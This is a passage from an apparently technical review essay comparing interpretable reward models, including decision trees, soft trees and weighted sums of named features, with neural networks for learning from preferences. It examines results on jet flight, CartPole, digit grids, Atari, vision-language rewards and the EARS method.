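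Bewley and colleagues separately tested rank agreement. For each task they generated 200 new trajectories, from nearly optimal to barely better than random, by giving agents the true reward and varying how carefully they planned. The comparison rule generally beat the variance rule on these trajectories, and the networks sometimes did slightly better than the comparison rule. So although the trees were better at predicting preferences, they were not generally better at ranking new flights.

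Rank agreement predicted regret better. The researchers mapped all 30 learned rewards for each task by how similarly they ranked the new trajectories. Rewards further from the true one on this map tended to train worse agents, though there were exceptions.

### What the best Chase tree had learned

The best Chase tree had 17 leaves, few enough to check against the true reward. It used all four features in that reward and recovered the altitude limit of 50. On the flights recorded during training, its rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.903.

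However, the tree had not learned that the ideal distance is 20. The lowest distance in any of its tests was 43.3, so below that, distance gave the agent no reason to move closer or back away. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the comparisons contained too little information about short distances. The agents still did well, perhaps because the tree also penalised moving away from the target, which may have acted as reward shaping. Episodes lasted only about twenty seconds, so the jets may also have spent little time close enough for the omission to matter. It could matter a great deal in longer flights, but someone reading the tree could spot it before running them.

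The researchers could also trace rewards back to the judge's choices. The low-altitude leaf contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In all 49 comparisons between a trajectory that had visited this leaf and one that had visited the neighbouring leaf, the judge preferred the second. Another leaf mistakenly gave a high reward for being more than 73 units from the target. Dividing credit equally among steps caused this error, because the leaf contained only a single step, which came from one of the best flights in the data.

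### Scarce, noisy and short-sighted feedback

Real judges give fewer labels and make mistakes, so Bewley and colleagues repeated the comparison under harder conditions, with five runs per condition. They varied the number of comparisons, the number of trajectories and the judge's error rate. They also tried a short-sighted judge, which gave less weight to the early part of each flight.

Trees and networks both lost little performance with only a quarter of the comparisons or a quarter of the trajectories, and extra data helped little. Performance did not fall significantly until the judge erred about one time in five. Networks remained better in most conditions, but the gap often narrowed. Averaged over the three tasks, it moved in the trees' favour as conditions got harder, except for rank agreement with a noisy judge.

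One would expect this pattern if restricted models need less data, as the argument about estimation error suggests. But the trees mostly caught up with the networks without overtaking them, and five runs per condition is a small sample for measuring a change in an already small gap.

The simulated errors were also mild, because the Bradley-Terry model concentrates them on near ties. With β = 10, the judge would misjudge A and B from the first section 27% of the time, but would misjudge A and C, whose returns differ by 95, less than once in 10,000 times. A person who misunderstands the task, or who always prefers dramatic-looking flights, could make large mistakes repeatedly, and these would do more harm than the same number of mistakes on near ties.

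### Whether the gap shrinks for less linear rewards

Bewley and colleagues noticed that the gap between trees and networks was widest on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum of three features, and narrowest on Land, where the true reward has the most terms and jumps. They suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear. They say in the results that testing this would take further experiments, but they state it as a finding in the 2023 conclusion.

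The Follow result makes sense because small trees represent slopes in several features poorly, as the leaf-count derivation showed. It is less clear whether the other two tasks fit the pattern. Land has more terms than Chase, but 11 of its 15 terms are plain multiples of features that the models received, and its largest jump is 10 points. Chase has a jump of 100 points and a preferred middle distance. One could reasonably call Chase the less linear of the two, in which case the trend disappears.

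Land should be hard for a small tree because its reward varies continuously with 11 features at once. The tree may still have performed adequately because many of those terms are small or tend to change together in flight. The networks' agreement with the true reward fell from Follow to Land, so the gap between the tree and the networks narrowed partly because the networks got worse.

Even if everyone agreed on the order, three tasks would be too few to test it. Three gaps in random order would match a predicted order one time in six, and the researchers proposed this order after seeing the results. The tasks also differ in their starting positions, how the target moves and how badly a random policy does. The last difference affects the ratio directly, because if random flying often takes the jet below altitude 50 on Chase, the large penalties inflate the denominator and make the tree's losses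 look smaller. A proper test would keep one task fixed and change only the true reward, for example by adding increasingly large altitude penalties to Follow.

The Follow task is also weak evidence that interpretable models in general lose accuracy, because the study did not test a weighted sum, which could have matched this task's reward exactly.

### Simulated judges and well-chosen features

The simulated judges chose between flights by adding up the rewards from each step, and the reward models are built on the assumption that judges do this. Real pilots may judge a flight by its worst moment, or by what they think would have happened next. They may also disagree with one another. Bewley and colleagues propose learning a separate tree for each expert, so that people can see where the experts differ.

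Success with a judge built from a formula does not guarantee success with people, because hand-written formulas can be poor substitutes for human judgement. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found that hand-written rewards for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement only 60.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The figure might be higher for the jet tasks, because following another aircraft depends less on style than acrobatics does.

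The features matter just as much. Trees and networks used the same list of features, chosen by engineers, so the comparison is fair. The learner still had to find the few relevant ones, which trees do explicitly with each test they add. But the study did not test lists that lacked an important quantity. With such a list, a network might learn the missing feature, which a 20-leaf tree could hardly do.

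The study also tested only one range of tree sizes. Trees could grow to 100 leaves, but pruning, which used the same penalty on leaves for every task, left about 20. Bewley and colleagues think tuning the penalty for each task might improve the results. Without results for several sizes, it is hard to say how much of the gap came from keeping the trees small enough to read. The tree settings came from an informal search and the network settings from earlier work, so more tuning could have improved either.

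### Later work on fitting trees

No replication of the aircraft study with real pilots seems to have appeared by late 2026. Bewley's January 2024 doctoral thesis, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists thorough user evaluations in real-world settings and better tree-learning algorithms as future work.

There has been more progress on the algorithms. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) also uses a splitting rule made for comparisons, but to choose between trade-offs in design problems rather than to train agents. Once a test has separated the two items in a comparison, the algorithm discards that comparison and works only on pairs the tree has not yet separated. This produces shallower trees. In the example with five trajectories, it would drop the six far-near pairs after the first test.

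*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis, describes a way to train axis-aligned trees by gradient descent, which adjusts all of a model's parameters together, and applies it to policies. Bewley and colleagues had used their four-step method because gradient training existed only for oblique trees. The new technique could in principle fit a reward tree directly to the judge's choices, without dividing credit equally among steps or choosing tests one at a time. Kalra and Brown had already trained reward trees directly on preferences in 2023, but they used soft, oblique trees and applied them to images and Atari games.

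## Experiments with decision trees on images and Atari games

The flight study could not show whether a readable tree can work from images, because engineers supplied its 30 named features. Kalra and Brown, at the University of Utah, tested this in a 2023 study, revised in 2024. Their trees nearly matched neural networks on small pictures of digits but scored well below a neural network on two Atari games. The highest-scoring trees on those games also used a type of output that cannot be traced to a single leaf.

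### How a soft tree computes a reward

A soft tree gives each branch of a test a probability instead of a yes or no. Its output therefore changes smoothly with its numbers, so gradient descent can train it. With many inputs, the formula for the probability is:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)))

The x's are the inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A larger k pushes the probability of going left closer to 0 or 1. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0.405, that probability is 0.60 when k = 1 and 0.98 when k = 10.

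Kalra and Brown tried two kinds of leaf. An interpolating leaf learns a value between a lowest and a highest reward that the designer sets. For a class leaf, the designer lists the permitted rewards, and the leaf learns a probability for each.

In an invented example, a tree with three tests and four interpolating leaves scores an image of a badly written 2, and the correct reward is the digit's value. The first test sends the image left with probability 0.6. The second test, on the left branch, sends it left with probability 0.3, and the third, on the right branch, sends it left with probability 0.2.

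| Leaf | Route | Probability of reaching it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, left | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 2 | left, right | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 2.0 |
| 3 | right, left | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.1 |
| 4 | right, right | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 2.9 |

The soft output multiplies each reward by its probability and adds the results: 0.18 + 0.84 + 0.008 + 0.928 = 1.96. The hard output is the reward of the most probable leaf, which is 2.0. The two outputs are close here, but they can differ more. If changing a few pixels lowers the first probability from 0.6 to 0.5, leaf 4 becomes the most probable. The hard output jumps to 2.9, while the soft output only rises to 2.02.

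With class leaves, the hard output also uses only the most probable reward within the leaf. If a leaf assigns probability 0.4 to a reward of 0, 0.3 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 3, its average reward is 1.2, but its hard output is 0.

Training the tree always uses its soft output, with the same Bradley-Terry loss as a neural reward model. The agent then learns from the finished tree's hard output, which was not fitted directly to the comparisons.

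### Balancing a pole

In CartPole, a standard benchmark, the agent balances a pole on a cart by moving the cart along a track. The true reward was 1 for every step on which the pole was within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. The tree took the cart's position and the pole's angle as inputs, and had three tests and four class leaves with permitted rewards of 0 and 1. The neural baseline had two layers of 16 units. Both learned from a simulated judge's 2,000 comparisons of 20-step clips of random behaviour.

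Agents trained on the tree's hard output scored the maximum of 200.0 in all ten runs, as did agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the tree's soft output averaged 190.9, and those trained on the network averaged 156.3.

This doesn't establish that the tree was the better reward model. Kalra and Brown report that three of the ten agents trained on the network's reward seemed to suffer from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of a skill already learned. If the other seven scored 200, those three averaged about 54. The cause could be the network's reward or the policy training. Scoring the failed agents by the network's reward, as Tien and colleagues did with their robots, would help show which.

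In a second test, the cart started between 2.35 and 2.45 units from the centre, at the edge of the permitted zone. Agents with the true reward still averaged 172.0. Agents with the hard tree averaged 7.7, those with the soft tree 8.8, and those with the network 20.7. The network's small lead came from a few unusually high results. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 8.8.

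Kalra and Brown attribute the failure to the data. When actions are random, the pole falls long before the cart leaves the zone, so the comparisons contain almost no evidence that position matters. That probably explains the network's failure, but the hard tree also had too few tests. The rewarded states form a rectangle on a plot of position against angle, which takes four straight cuts to separate, and the tree had only three tests. Even with better data, its hard output could not have matched the true reward.

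### Pictures of digits

The next tasks used grids in which each cell contained a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit, and the cell's true reward was the value of that digit. The trees had four leaves for a five-by-five grid with digits from 0 to 3, and 16 leaves for a ten-by-ten grid with digits from 0 to 9. Each test in these trees used a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. The neural baseline had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers.

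Kalra and Brown measured preference accuracy on 25,000 held-out comparisons. They measured return as a percentage of the best policy's return, averaged over 100 grids. The trees in this table have interpolating leaves.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 0–3 | Return, 0–3 | Accuracy, 0–9 | Return, 0–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 96.5% | 98.1% | 90.8% | 97.3% |
| Tree, hard output | 94.1% | 95.3% | 81.8% | 92.9% |
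| Neural network | 99.2% | 99.5% | 92.4% | 97.7% |

With soft output, the trees almost match the network. On digits 0 to 9, the hard tree trails the network by 10.6 points in accuracy and 4.8 points in return. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, while a random policy earns 7.9% of the best return. Relative to these baselines, the hard tree achieves 75% of the network's gain in accuracy and 95% of its gain in return.

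The smaller loss of return makes sense, because a tree that confuses 7s with 8s will get many close comparisons wrong, but an agent that settles on a 7 instead of an 8 loses only one point per step. Judging the hard tree by preference accuracy alone would have been too pessimistic about the policies it trains.

The class leaves did much worse, with soft-output returns of 71.7% on digits 0 to 3 and 79.6% on digits 0 to 9. A class leaf can average to any value between its lowest and highest permitted rewards, so the two kinds of tree can represent the same soft rewards, and the difference must come from training. On digits 0 to 3, all three tests in the class-leaf tree had learned nearly the same visual feature, and the tree's hard output was always either 0 or 3. If Kalra and Brown had tried only class leaves, they might have concluded that a small tree must lose more than a quarter of the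 return on images.

The small tree was easy to read. A picture of each test came from switching single pixels on and off in a blank image and recording how the routing changed. The first test separated 1s and 2s from 0s and 3s, using pixels low in the middle of the image. The other two tests separated 1s from 2s and 0s from 3s. The leaves' rewards were close to the true digits.

The larger tree was not easy to interpret. Its first test roughly separated upright digits from rounded ones, but 2s, 3s and 8s could go down either branch depending on the handwriting. Kalra and Brown acknowledge that it is hard to say exactly how this tree routes digits, although it has only 16 leaves and Bewley and colleagues consider trees with up to 20 readily interpretable. A leaf limit that works for tests such as "altitude below 50" is too high when each test is a picture.

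### Breakout and Beam Rider

The Atari tasks were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and Beam Rider, a shooting game. The input was four successive frames of 84 by 84 pixels. Kalra and Brown used trees with three tests and four interpolating leaves, and put a layer of pattern detectors inside each test.

The data and the neural baseline came from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). Brown, Goo and colleagues had ranked games played by partly trained agents and fitted a network with four convolutional layers to the rankings, hiding the game score from the network.

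Some leaves in the first trees were unreachable, so Kalra and Brown trained a second set with a penalty that pushes each test to split the states about evenly. They trained ten agents on each version with A2C, a standard algorithm, for 10 million steps. The table gives the interquartile mean of the game score, with the ordinary mean in brackets.

| Reward model | Breakout | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|
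| Tree, soft output | 12.8 (20.2) | 94.9 (237.2) |
| Tree, hard output | 16.6 (50.0) | 64.1 (189.4) |
| Tree with penalty, soft output | 29.3 (83.5) | 30.2 (39.9) |
| Tree with penalty, hard output | 15.0 (51.5) | 7.6 (107.6) |
| Neural network | 48.9 (58.3) | 254.9 (323.1) |

On Breakout, the best tree has a higher mean score than the network (83.5 against 58.3) but a lower interquartile mean (29.3 against 48.9). A few very good runs can produce this pattern. For example, if eight runs scored 30 and two scored 300, the mean would be 84 and the interquartile mean 30. The tree's larger standard deviation (130.9 against 42.4) also suggests a few extreme scores. The tree can therefore occasionally train a strong Breakout agent, but the network is the safer choice for anyone who can do only one run.

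The Beam Rider scores are harder to interpret because all of them are lower than the score for random play. *Agent57* (2020) reports that random play earns 363.9 on Beam Rider and 1.7 on Breakout. The agents Kalra and Brown examined, with both kinds of reward, moved to one end of the screen and stayed alive without firing. Since neither reward model produced an agent that could play, the gap between 94.9 and 254.9 is weak evidence of which model is more accurate.

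The baseline can do far better with a different training algorithm. Using the same kind of network with PPO, Brown and colleagues reached 221.3 on Breakout and 3,335.7 on Beam Rider. Those figures are from the best of three runs, which inflates them, but that alone cannot explain a thirteenfold difference on Beam Rider. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists scores of 299 and 7,973 for PPO trained on the real game score for 200 million steps. Kalra and Brown did not train A2C on the real score, so readers cannot calculate an oracle regret ratio or tell how much of the shortfall comes from the rewards and how much from the policy training.

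### Why hard output might do worse

Kalra and Brown conclude that getting the best Atari results meant losing interpretability, because the top tree score on each game came from soft output. They suspect that hard output gives too sparse a signal, since a four-leaf tree can produce only four different rewards and many successive frames will earn the same one. An agent learns slowly when everything it does earns about the same reward, as explained in the earlier discussion of reward variance.

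The pattern in the scores is weaker than this conclusion implies. Soft output beat hard output in three of the four comparisons by interquartile mean, but in only two by ordinary mean. Hard output did better on both measures in Breakout without the penalty, even though two of the four leaves were unreachable there. Hard output could therefore take only two values, which should have made it the sparsest signal of all.

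On digits 0 to 9, switching from soft to hard output cut preference accuracy from 90.8% to 81.8%. Sparse rewards can't explain this drop either, because measuring preference accuracy doesn't involve an agent. The more likely cause is that training fitted the soft output, which the hard output only approximates.

Experiments with tree policies support this explanation. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained soft trees to choose actions and then converted them to ordinary trees. The conversion lowered scores from 500, the maximum, to 128 on a version of CartPole, and from −310 to −1,343 on Pendulum, where scores are negative. The researchers also trained ordinary trees from the start, using a method that rounds every test to yes or no when the tree acts but ignores the rounding when it computes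 adjustments. These trees scored 500 on CartPole and −323 on Pendulum, which shows that ordinary trees can do well on both tasks and that the conversion caused the losses.

The parallel is imperfect because the conversion also reduced each test to a single feature, a bigger change than Kalra and Brown made, and because it involved a policy rather than a reward. But the method could be tried on rewards. If a tree trained with hard tests throughout still produced poor Atari agents, the case for sparsity would be much stronger.

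Another possibility is that four leaves are too few without blending. *Variational Boosted Soft Trees* (2023) notes that a shallow soft tree can perform as well as a deep hard one. A deeper hard tree might therefore recover the lost performance, but the larger digit tree, with 15 tests, was already difficult to read.

Each test in the Atari trees had one layer of detectors, while the network had four. This could explain why the trees did worse than the network, though not the difference between soft and hard output. The trees may have lost because they processed the images less well, rather than because a tree is a worse way to combine the detected features. Separating these explanations would require giving the tree and the network the same detectors. I think this is the most useful experiment missing from the study.

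### What reading the trees revealed

Three faults were visible in the trees before any agent had trained on them. In CartPole, the tree's tests depended almost entirely on the pole's angle, so a reader could see that the reward did nothing to keep the cart in its zone. Kalra and Brown call this a silent misalignment, because agents trained with this reward do well until the starting position changes.

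For the Atari trees, the researchers sorted frames by how likely each test was to send them left, and looked at the two extremes. The Breakout tree rewarded frames with many bricks missing and showed no sign of detecting the ball hitting a brick, which is what earns points. This is a fairly harmless kind of causal confusion, since an agent has to hit bricks to make them disappear.

The Beam Rider tree had a worse fault. It gave a reward of 1 to frames in which the player seemed about to hit an enemy ship, and 0 to frames in which the ship had just exploded. Destroying a ship and losing a life both produce a yellow flash, and the tree had apparently learned to give every flash a low reward. This fits the behaviour of the agents that never fired.

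These are real discoveries, but the study doesn't show that they required a tree. The people who found the faults had built the models and knew the true rewards. They also read the Atari trees by looking at example frames, because even with a single detector each test would have about 1,700 weights, too many to read directly. Anyone can sort frames by a neural network's output in the same way, and Brown and colleagues had published the frames their network scored highest and lowest. A tree lets people sort the frames separately at each test, which may make a fault easier to find. Testing that would require people who don't know the true reward to inspect both models.

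### Named features from vision-language models

Most later work processes pixels with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text, instead of a readable model. The network answers questions about the image, and a readable formula turns the answers into a reward, so only this last step is interpretable.

The most thorough comparison with opaque models is by Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, who score computer-generated pictures and videos. Their model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about a picture, such as whether the hands avoid obvious errors, or 64 about a video. The reward is a weighted sum:

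reward = w₁ × [answer 1 is yes] + w₂ × [answer 2 is yes] + …

They learned the weights from human preferences and set negative weights to zero, because every question is about something desirable. On a standard set of picture comparisons, the weighted sum predicted 81.7% of human choices, against 83.5% for the best opaque model. On their own set of six-second videos, it predicted 72.1%, against 62.5% for the runner-up, but the runner-up was designed for still pictures.

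The weights needed little data. Accuracy on pictures was 77.6% with 200 comparisons and stopped improving at about 4,000, as one would expect of a model with so few numbers to estimate. Training the network to answer the questions took far more data, which the opaque models did not have. Xu and colleagues collected about five million human answers and trained the network on a balanced sample of about 187,000 of them. The network was still right on only 79% to 84% of test questions for pictures and 65% to 75% for videos, depending on the category. The near tie on pictures is good evidence that a weighted sum can be competitive, but measuring how much accuracy it sacrifices, if any, would require training a neural network on the same 61 answers.

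Xu and colleagues also used the reward to improve a video generator, and people preferred the resulting videos to those from a generator tuned with an opaque video reward. This may be partly because they trained only on pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other in every category, such as stability and realism. An opaque reward with a single score would not have let them filter pairs this way.

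*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model whose weights on 21 named qualities change with each input. The model beats earlier open-source reward models on a benchmark of image-and-text preferences. But a network sets the weights, so a person can see why one answer got its score without knowing how the next will be scored.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine, a small flowchart that records which parts of a task are complete and gives the agent a reward for each advance. A vision-language model classifies statements such as "the drawer is open" as true or false in each image. On all 12 tasks, which involved grids, a simulated robot arm and a 3D world, agents trained this way succeeded more often than agents rewarded by a vision-language model that judged the whole task at once. The reward-machine agents succeeded 98%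 of the time at opening a drawer and a window, compared with 73% for the other agents, and 87% of the time at placing a cube in the drawer, compared with 6%.

The readable reward had an advantage because experts wrote the statements and flowcharts used to train the agents. With the opaque rewards, the order of the steps had to be inferred from a sentence. A language model wrote an equivalent flowchart from the task description in 114 of 120 attempts, so the experts' help may not be essential, but the published success rates depend on it.

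Parac and colleagues also measured how much the vision-language model's mistakes in reading images reduced success. Replacing its labels with perfect ones barely changed success on 11 tasks. On the twelfth, closing and locking the drawer and window, success rose from 53% to 97%, because the model was bad at recognising when they were closed. The flowchart was adequate for that task, and the loss came from the opaque model that supplied its labels.

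Their results are also relevant to the choice between soft and hard output. The simplest version of the method treats every label as correct and tracks a single position in the flowchart. The full version tracks a probability for each position, and it raised success on the closing and locking task from 16% to 53%. A version that used probabilities without knowledge of which events can occur together or in sequence reached only 13%, so probabilities alone didn't help. Unlike the soft output of an Atari tree, these probabilities belong to named stages of a task, so a person can still interpret them.

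Other researchers use vision-language models to write the reward as a program. Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Code as Reward*, found that such programs could train agents better than the tasks' built-in sparse rewards. In *RoboStep* (2026), one model writes a program that rewards a robot step by step, and a smaller model checks from images whether each step is complete. According to *Subgoals as Compass* (2026), rewards from vision-language models, including those written as code, often stay flat during long tasks. Kalra and Brown suspected the same problem in hard trees.

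As of late 2026, small images of digits seem to be the hardest images on which a reward tree working directly from pixels has come close to matching a neural network. The stronger results on photographs, videos and robot scenes all rely on a network to supply the features. These results don't show how much accuracy a readable formula loses once the features are available. That is easier to measure in tasks where people can compute the features exactly.

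## Experiments with weighted sums of named features

A weighted sum is most likely to match a neural network when people can compute the right features exactly. Weighted sums were also the usual choice in early work on learning from preferences. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between simulated driving trajectories, and learned from their choices how much weight each person gave to features such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed. Because there are only a few weights, people can read the result, and an algorithm can track which combinations of weights still fit the answers and pick the next question to rule out as many of them as possible.

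But the drivers' learned rewards were very similar. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) report in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* that the best trajectories under those rewards were almost indistinguishable, which suggests that the features were too limited to express personal driving styles. Researchers who learned rewards from demonstrations met a similar limit. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that many robotics tasks needed non-linear rewards. In an example from *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a weighted sum of map features gave the whole map a uniformly high cost, while a method that built new non-linear features did significantly better. The field moved towards neural networks because they build such features themselves.

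### Features from a language model

Language models have reduced the work of writing features by hand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), which starts with a structured conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The two copies list objectives that people might have, drop those that cannot be measured from the agent's observations, and write the rest as short Python functions. They also guess the range of each feature's total over an episode.

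EARS then learns the weights without running the simulator. A trajectory's return under a weighted sum depends only on the total of each feature, so a judge can compare two lists of totals instead of two real trajectories. EARS generates these totals at random within the guessed ranges. The two lists in each comparison differ in at most two features, and EARS chooses the pair on which the rewards that fit the judge's earlier answers disagree most.

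Suppose each unit of critical illness subtracts *a* points and each unit of lockdown severity subtracts *b*. Option P has totals of 2 and 150, and option Q has totals of 5 and 40. Their returns are −(2*a* + 150*b*) and −(5*a* + 40*b*). If the judge prefers P, then 3*a* must exceed 110*b*, so the weight on illness must be more than about 36.7 times the weight on lockdown. The next question can be whether the ratio is above 100, and later questions can narrow it further.

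Many of these imagined trajectories could never happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program or a language model for all the judging in their tests, so they leave open whether people could judge such trajectories sensibly.

### How well the learned weights ranked trajectories

The tests used three simulators from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. The agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or controls autonomous cars in highway traffic. Each task has two true rewards. The second pandemic reward is

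reward = −10 × critical − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |change in stage|

where *critical* is the share of the population that is critically ill and *stage* is the lockdown level, from 0 to 4. The first pandemic reward adds a penalty for tightening the rules when infections are low.

All six true rewards are sums of at most four terms, some of which switch off after a crash or a death. A weighted sum could therefore match any of them exactly if the language models wrote the right features. The tests thus favour weighted sums, though perhaps no more than many real engineering problems do.

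The table gives rank agreement with the true reward, measured with the coefficient from Muslimani and colleagues and averaged over three runs. In the middle column, a simulated judge made 2,000 noisy choices based on the true reward. In the last column, Gemini 3 was the judge and had a detailed description of the true reward, including how to trade one term against another.

| True reward | Simulated judge | Language model as judge |
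|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, first | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, second | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, first (health risk) | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, second (cost) | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, second (average speed) | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Without ties, an agreement of 0.94 means the reward ranks 97% of pairs correctly, and 0.32 means 66%. The drop to 0.32 probably came more from the language model's judgements than from the weighted-sum form, since weighted sums reached 0.73 on the same reward with the simulated judge.

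The worst results were on the first traffic reward, which combines speed, following distance and smooth driving. With the detailed description, agreement was 0.20 and the standard error was just as large. With a more realistic description, of the kind a careful client might write, agreement was about zero, so the learned reward ranked trajectories no better than chance. When the language model wrote the whole reward from that description, agreement was 0.27.

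The insulin scores need careful interpretation because both true rewards subtract 10 trillion points if the patient dies, which outweighs everything else in the episode. Any reward with a large enough penalty for death will therefore match them in ranking every fatal trajectory below every non-fatal one, even if it scores insulin doses badly.

Another experiment shows how much the features matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the weighted sum but replaced the designed features with the raw observation variables. Agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. They attribute the drop to the large number of irrelevant variables, which were the subject of many of the questions. Another likely reason is that a weighted sum of glucose readings cannot favour a healthy middle value, the same problem that raw distance posed in the jet chase.

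### Why EARS did better than two neural models

For comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained two neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, on preferences between real trajectories. One took the total of each raw variable over the trajectory as input, and the other took the variables from every step, joined end to end. EARS needed substantially fewer comparisons than the network with joined steps and tended to match or outperform the network with totals.

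The networks had much worse inputs than the weighted sums, so these results do not show that weighted sums are more accurate. An insulin episode has 5,760 steps with 96 observed variables each, so joining the steps gives an input of about 550,000 numbers. The first layer alone then has about 35 million weights. Neural reward models usually avoid this by applying one small network to each step and adding up the scores.

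The network given totals had too little information. Glucose readings of 110 and 110 have the same total as readings of 50 and 170, so no network can distinguish the two patients from the total alone, although 50 is dangerously low. EARS computes its features at each step before adding them up, so a feature such as "distance from the healthy range" preserves the difference.

The training data differed too. EARS chose informative questions, while the networks learned from random pairs. But the networks' training trajectories, like the test trajectories, came from agents trained on the true reward, which should have helped the networks.

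In the runs with a simulated judge, information about the test answers also leaked into the training labels. The true reward scores real states, but an imagined trajectory has only feature totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore built a substitute judge that scores totals, and fitted it to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories. EARS then learned from that judge's choices. The effect may be small, because a handful of weights cannot encode the order of 500 trajectories, but the middle column of the table probably overstates how well the rewards would rank new trajectories. The runs with a language model as judge don't have this problem.

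Finally, the researchers trained no agents on the learned rewards. They explain that training in these simulators takes a lot of computation, and that rank agreement tests a reward on all the trajectories instead of only the best ones. But an agent may find high-scoring behaviour that none of the 500 trajectories contains. The simulators would have been well suited to checking this, because Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt assembled them to study what agents do when their rewards are slightly wrong.

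A cleaner experiment would vary the features and the form of the model separately. The existing results cover weighted sums on designed features, weighted sums on raw variables and networks on raw variables, but not a network that scores each step from the designed features. Researchers could fit that network and the weighted sum to the same comparisons, with a judge built without the test trajectories, and then train agents on both. Any advantage for the network would then measure the loss from using the linear form.

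### Weighted sums and networks with similar inputs

*Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) uses a similar design but learns from demonstrations instead of preferences. A planning algorithm produced 50 expert trajectories for each of six traffic scenarios. The researchers fitted a weighted sum and a two-layer network to these trajectories, using seven features, including speed, lane position, acceleration and collisions. The planner then drove with each learned reward, so the comparison covers driving behaviour as well as fit to the expert trajectories.

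On average, the cars were 1.30 metres from the nearest expert trajectories with the network and 1.98 metres with the weighted sum. The table shows how each reward changed this distance compared with a reward tuned by hand over several days. Negative numbers are better.

| Scenario | Weighted sum | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a merge | −0.02 m | −0.04 m |
| Reacting to an approaching vehicle | −1.56 m | −3.58 m |
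| Merging into moving traffic | −1.14 m | −1.22 m |
| Adjusting position, then merging | −0.49 m | −0.40 m |
| Changing lane to let another car merge | +1.54 m | −0.38 m |
| Delaying a lane change while another car merges | −0.67 m | −0.76 m |

Almost all of the network's advantage comes from two scenarios. In the other four, the rewards' results are within 0.1 metres of each other. The weighted sum did worst when the car had to change lane for another vehicle, where the share of trajectories with collisions was also five percentage points higher than with the hand-tuned reward. In the other five scenarios, the weighted sum brought the cars closer to the experts than the hand-tuned reward did.

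The network received slightly more information than the weighted sum. Its inputs also included the previous step's values for three features (desired lane, desired speed and position within the lane), so it could reward a change from one step to the next. Adding these inputs to the weighted sum might have closed part of the gap, but Kurzer and colleagues did not test this.

Katz and colleagues compared the two forms of reward using the preferences of 15 licensed drivers, who each made 100 choices for training and validation and another 75 for testing. The simpler reward was a weighted sum of four hand-written features: lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. The richer one added a fifth feature, which a small network computed from the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance from the other car.

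The extra feature improved preference accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2 and 21 percentage points. With 75 test questions, that range runs from only one or two answers to about 16. The remaining driver already had the highest accuracy with the four written features. Those four features were therefore adequate for some drivers but clearly inadequate for others.

Since the network received much the same information as the written features, the gain must have come mainly from how the network used that information. The written heading feature is a sine curve, which falls gently as the car turns away from straight ahead. One driver's learned feature peaked sharply at straight ahead. Someone who saw that curve could write a sharper heading feature and keep the reward readable. Other parts of the learned feature would be harder to copy, because the feature mixed heading, speed and distance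 from the other car.

### Choosing a few features from a long list

If nobody knows which features matter, a learner can start with a long list and set most of the weights to zero. The usual way is to add a penalty to the training loss:

loss + β × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Like Rudin's penalty on model size, this removes any feature that does not improve the predictions enough. A larger β leaves fewer features.

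Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, calculate how much less data a learner needs if it uses the fact that most weights are zero. Suppose only *k* of *d* features matter and the learner has *n* comparisons. The best guaranteed squared error is proportional to *d*/*n* if the learner ignores this sparsity, and to *k* × ln(*d*/*k*)/*n* if it uses it. If four features out of 1,000 matter, *k* × ln(*d*/*k*) is about 22, so, ignoring constants, the learner needs about 1/45 as many comparisons for the same error.

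The penalty nearly achieves this rate if the features are not too strongly correlated. Without that condition, the proof guarantees only that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. This is a limitation for feature lists like the one in the jet experiments, which includes both total and horizontal distance.

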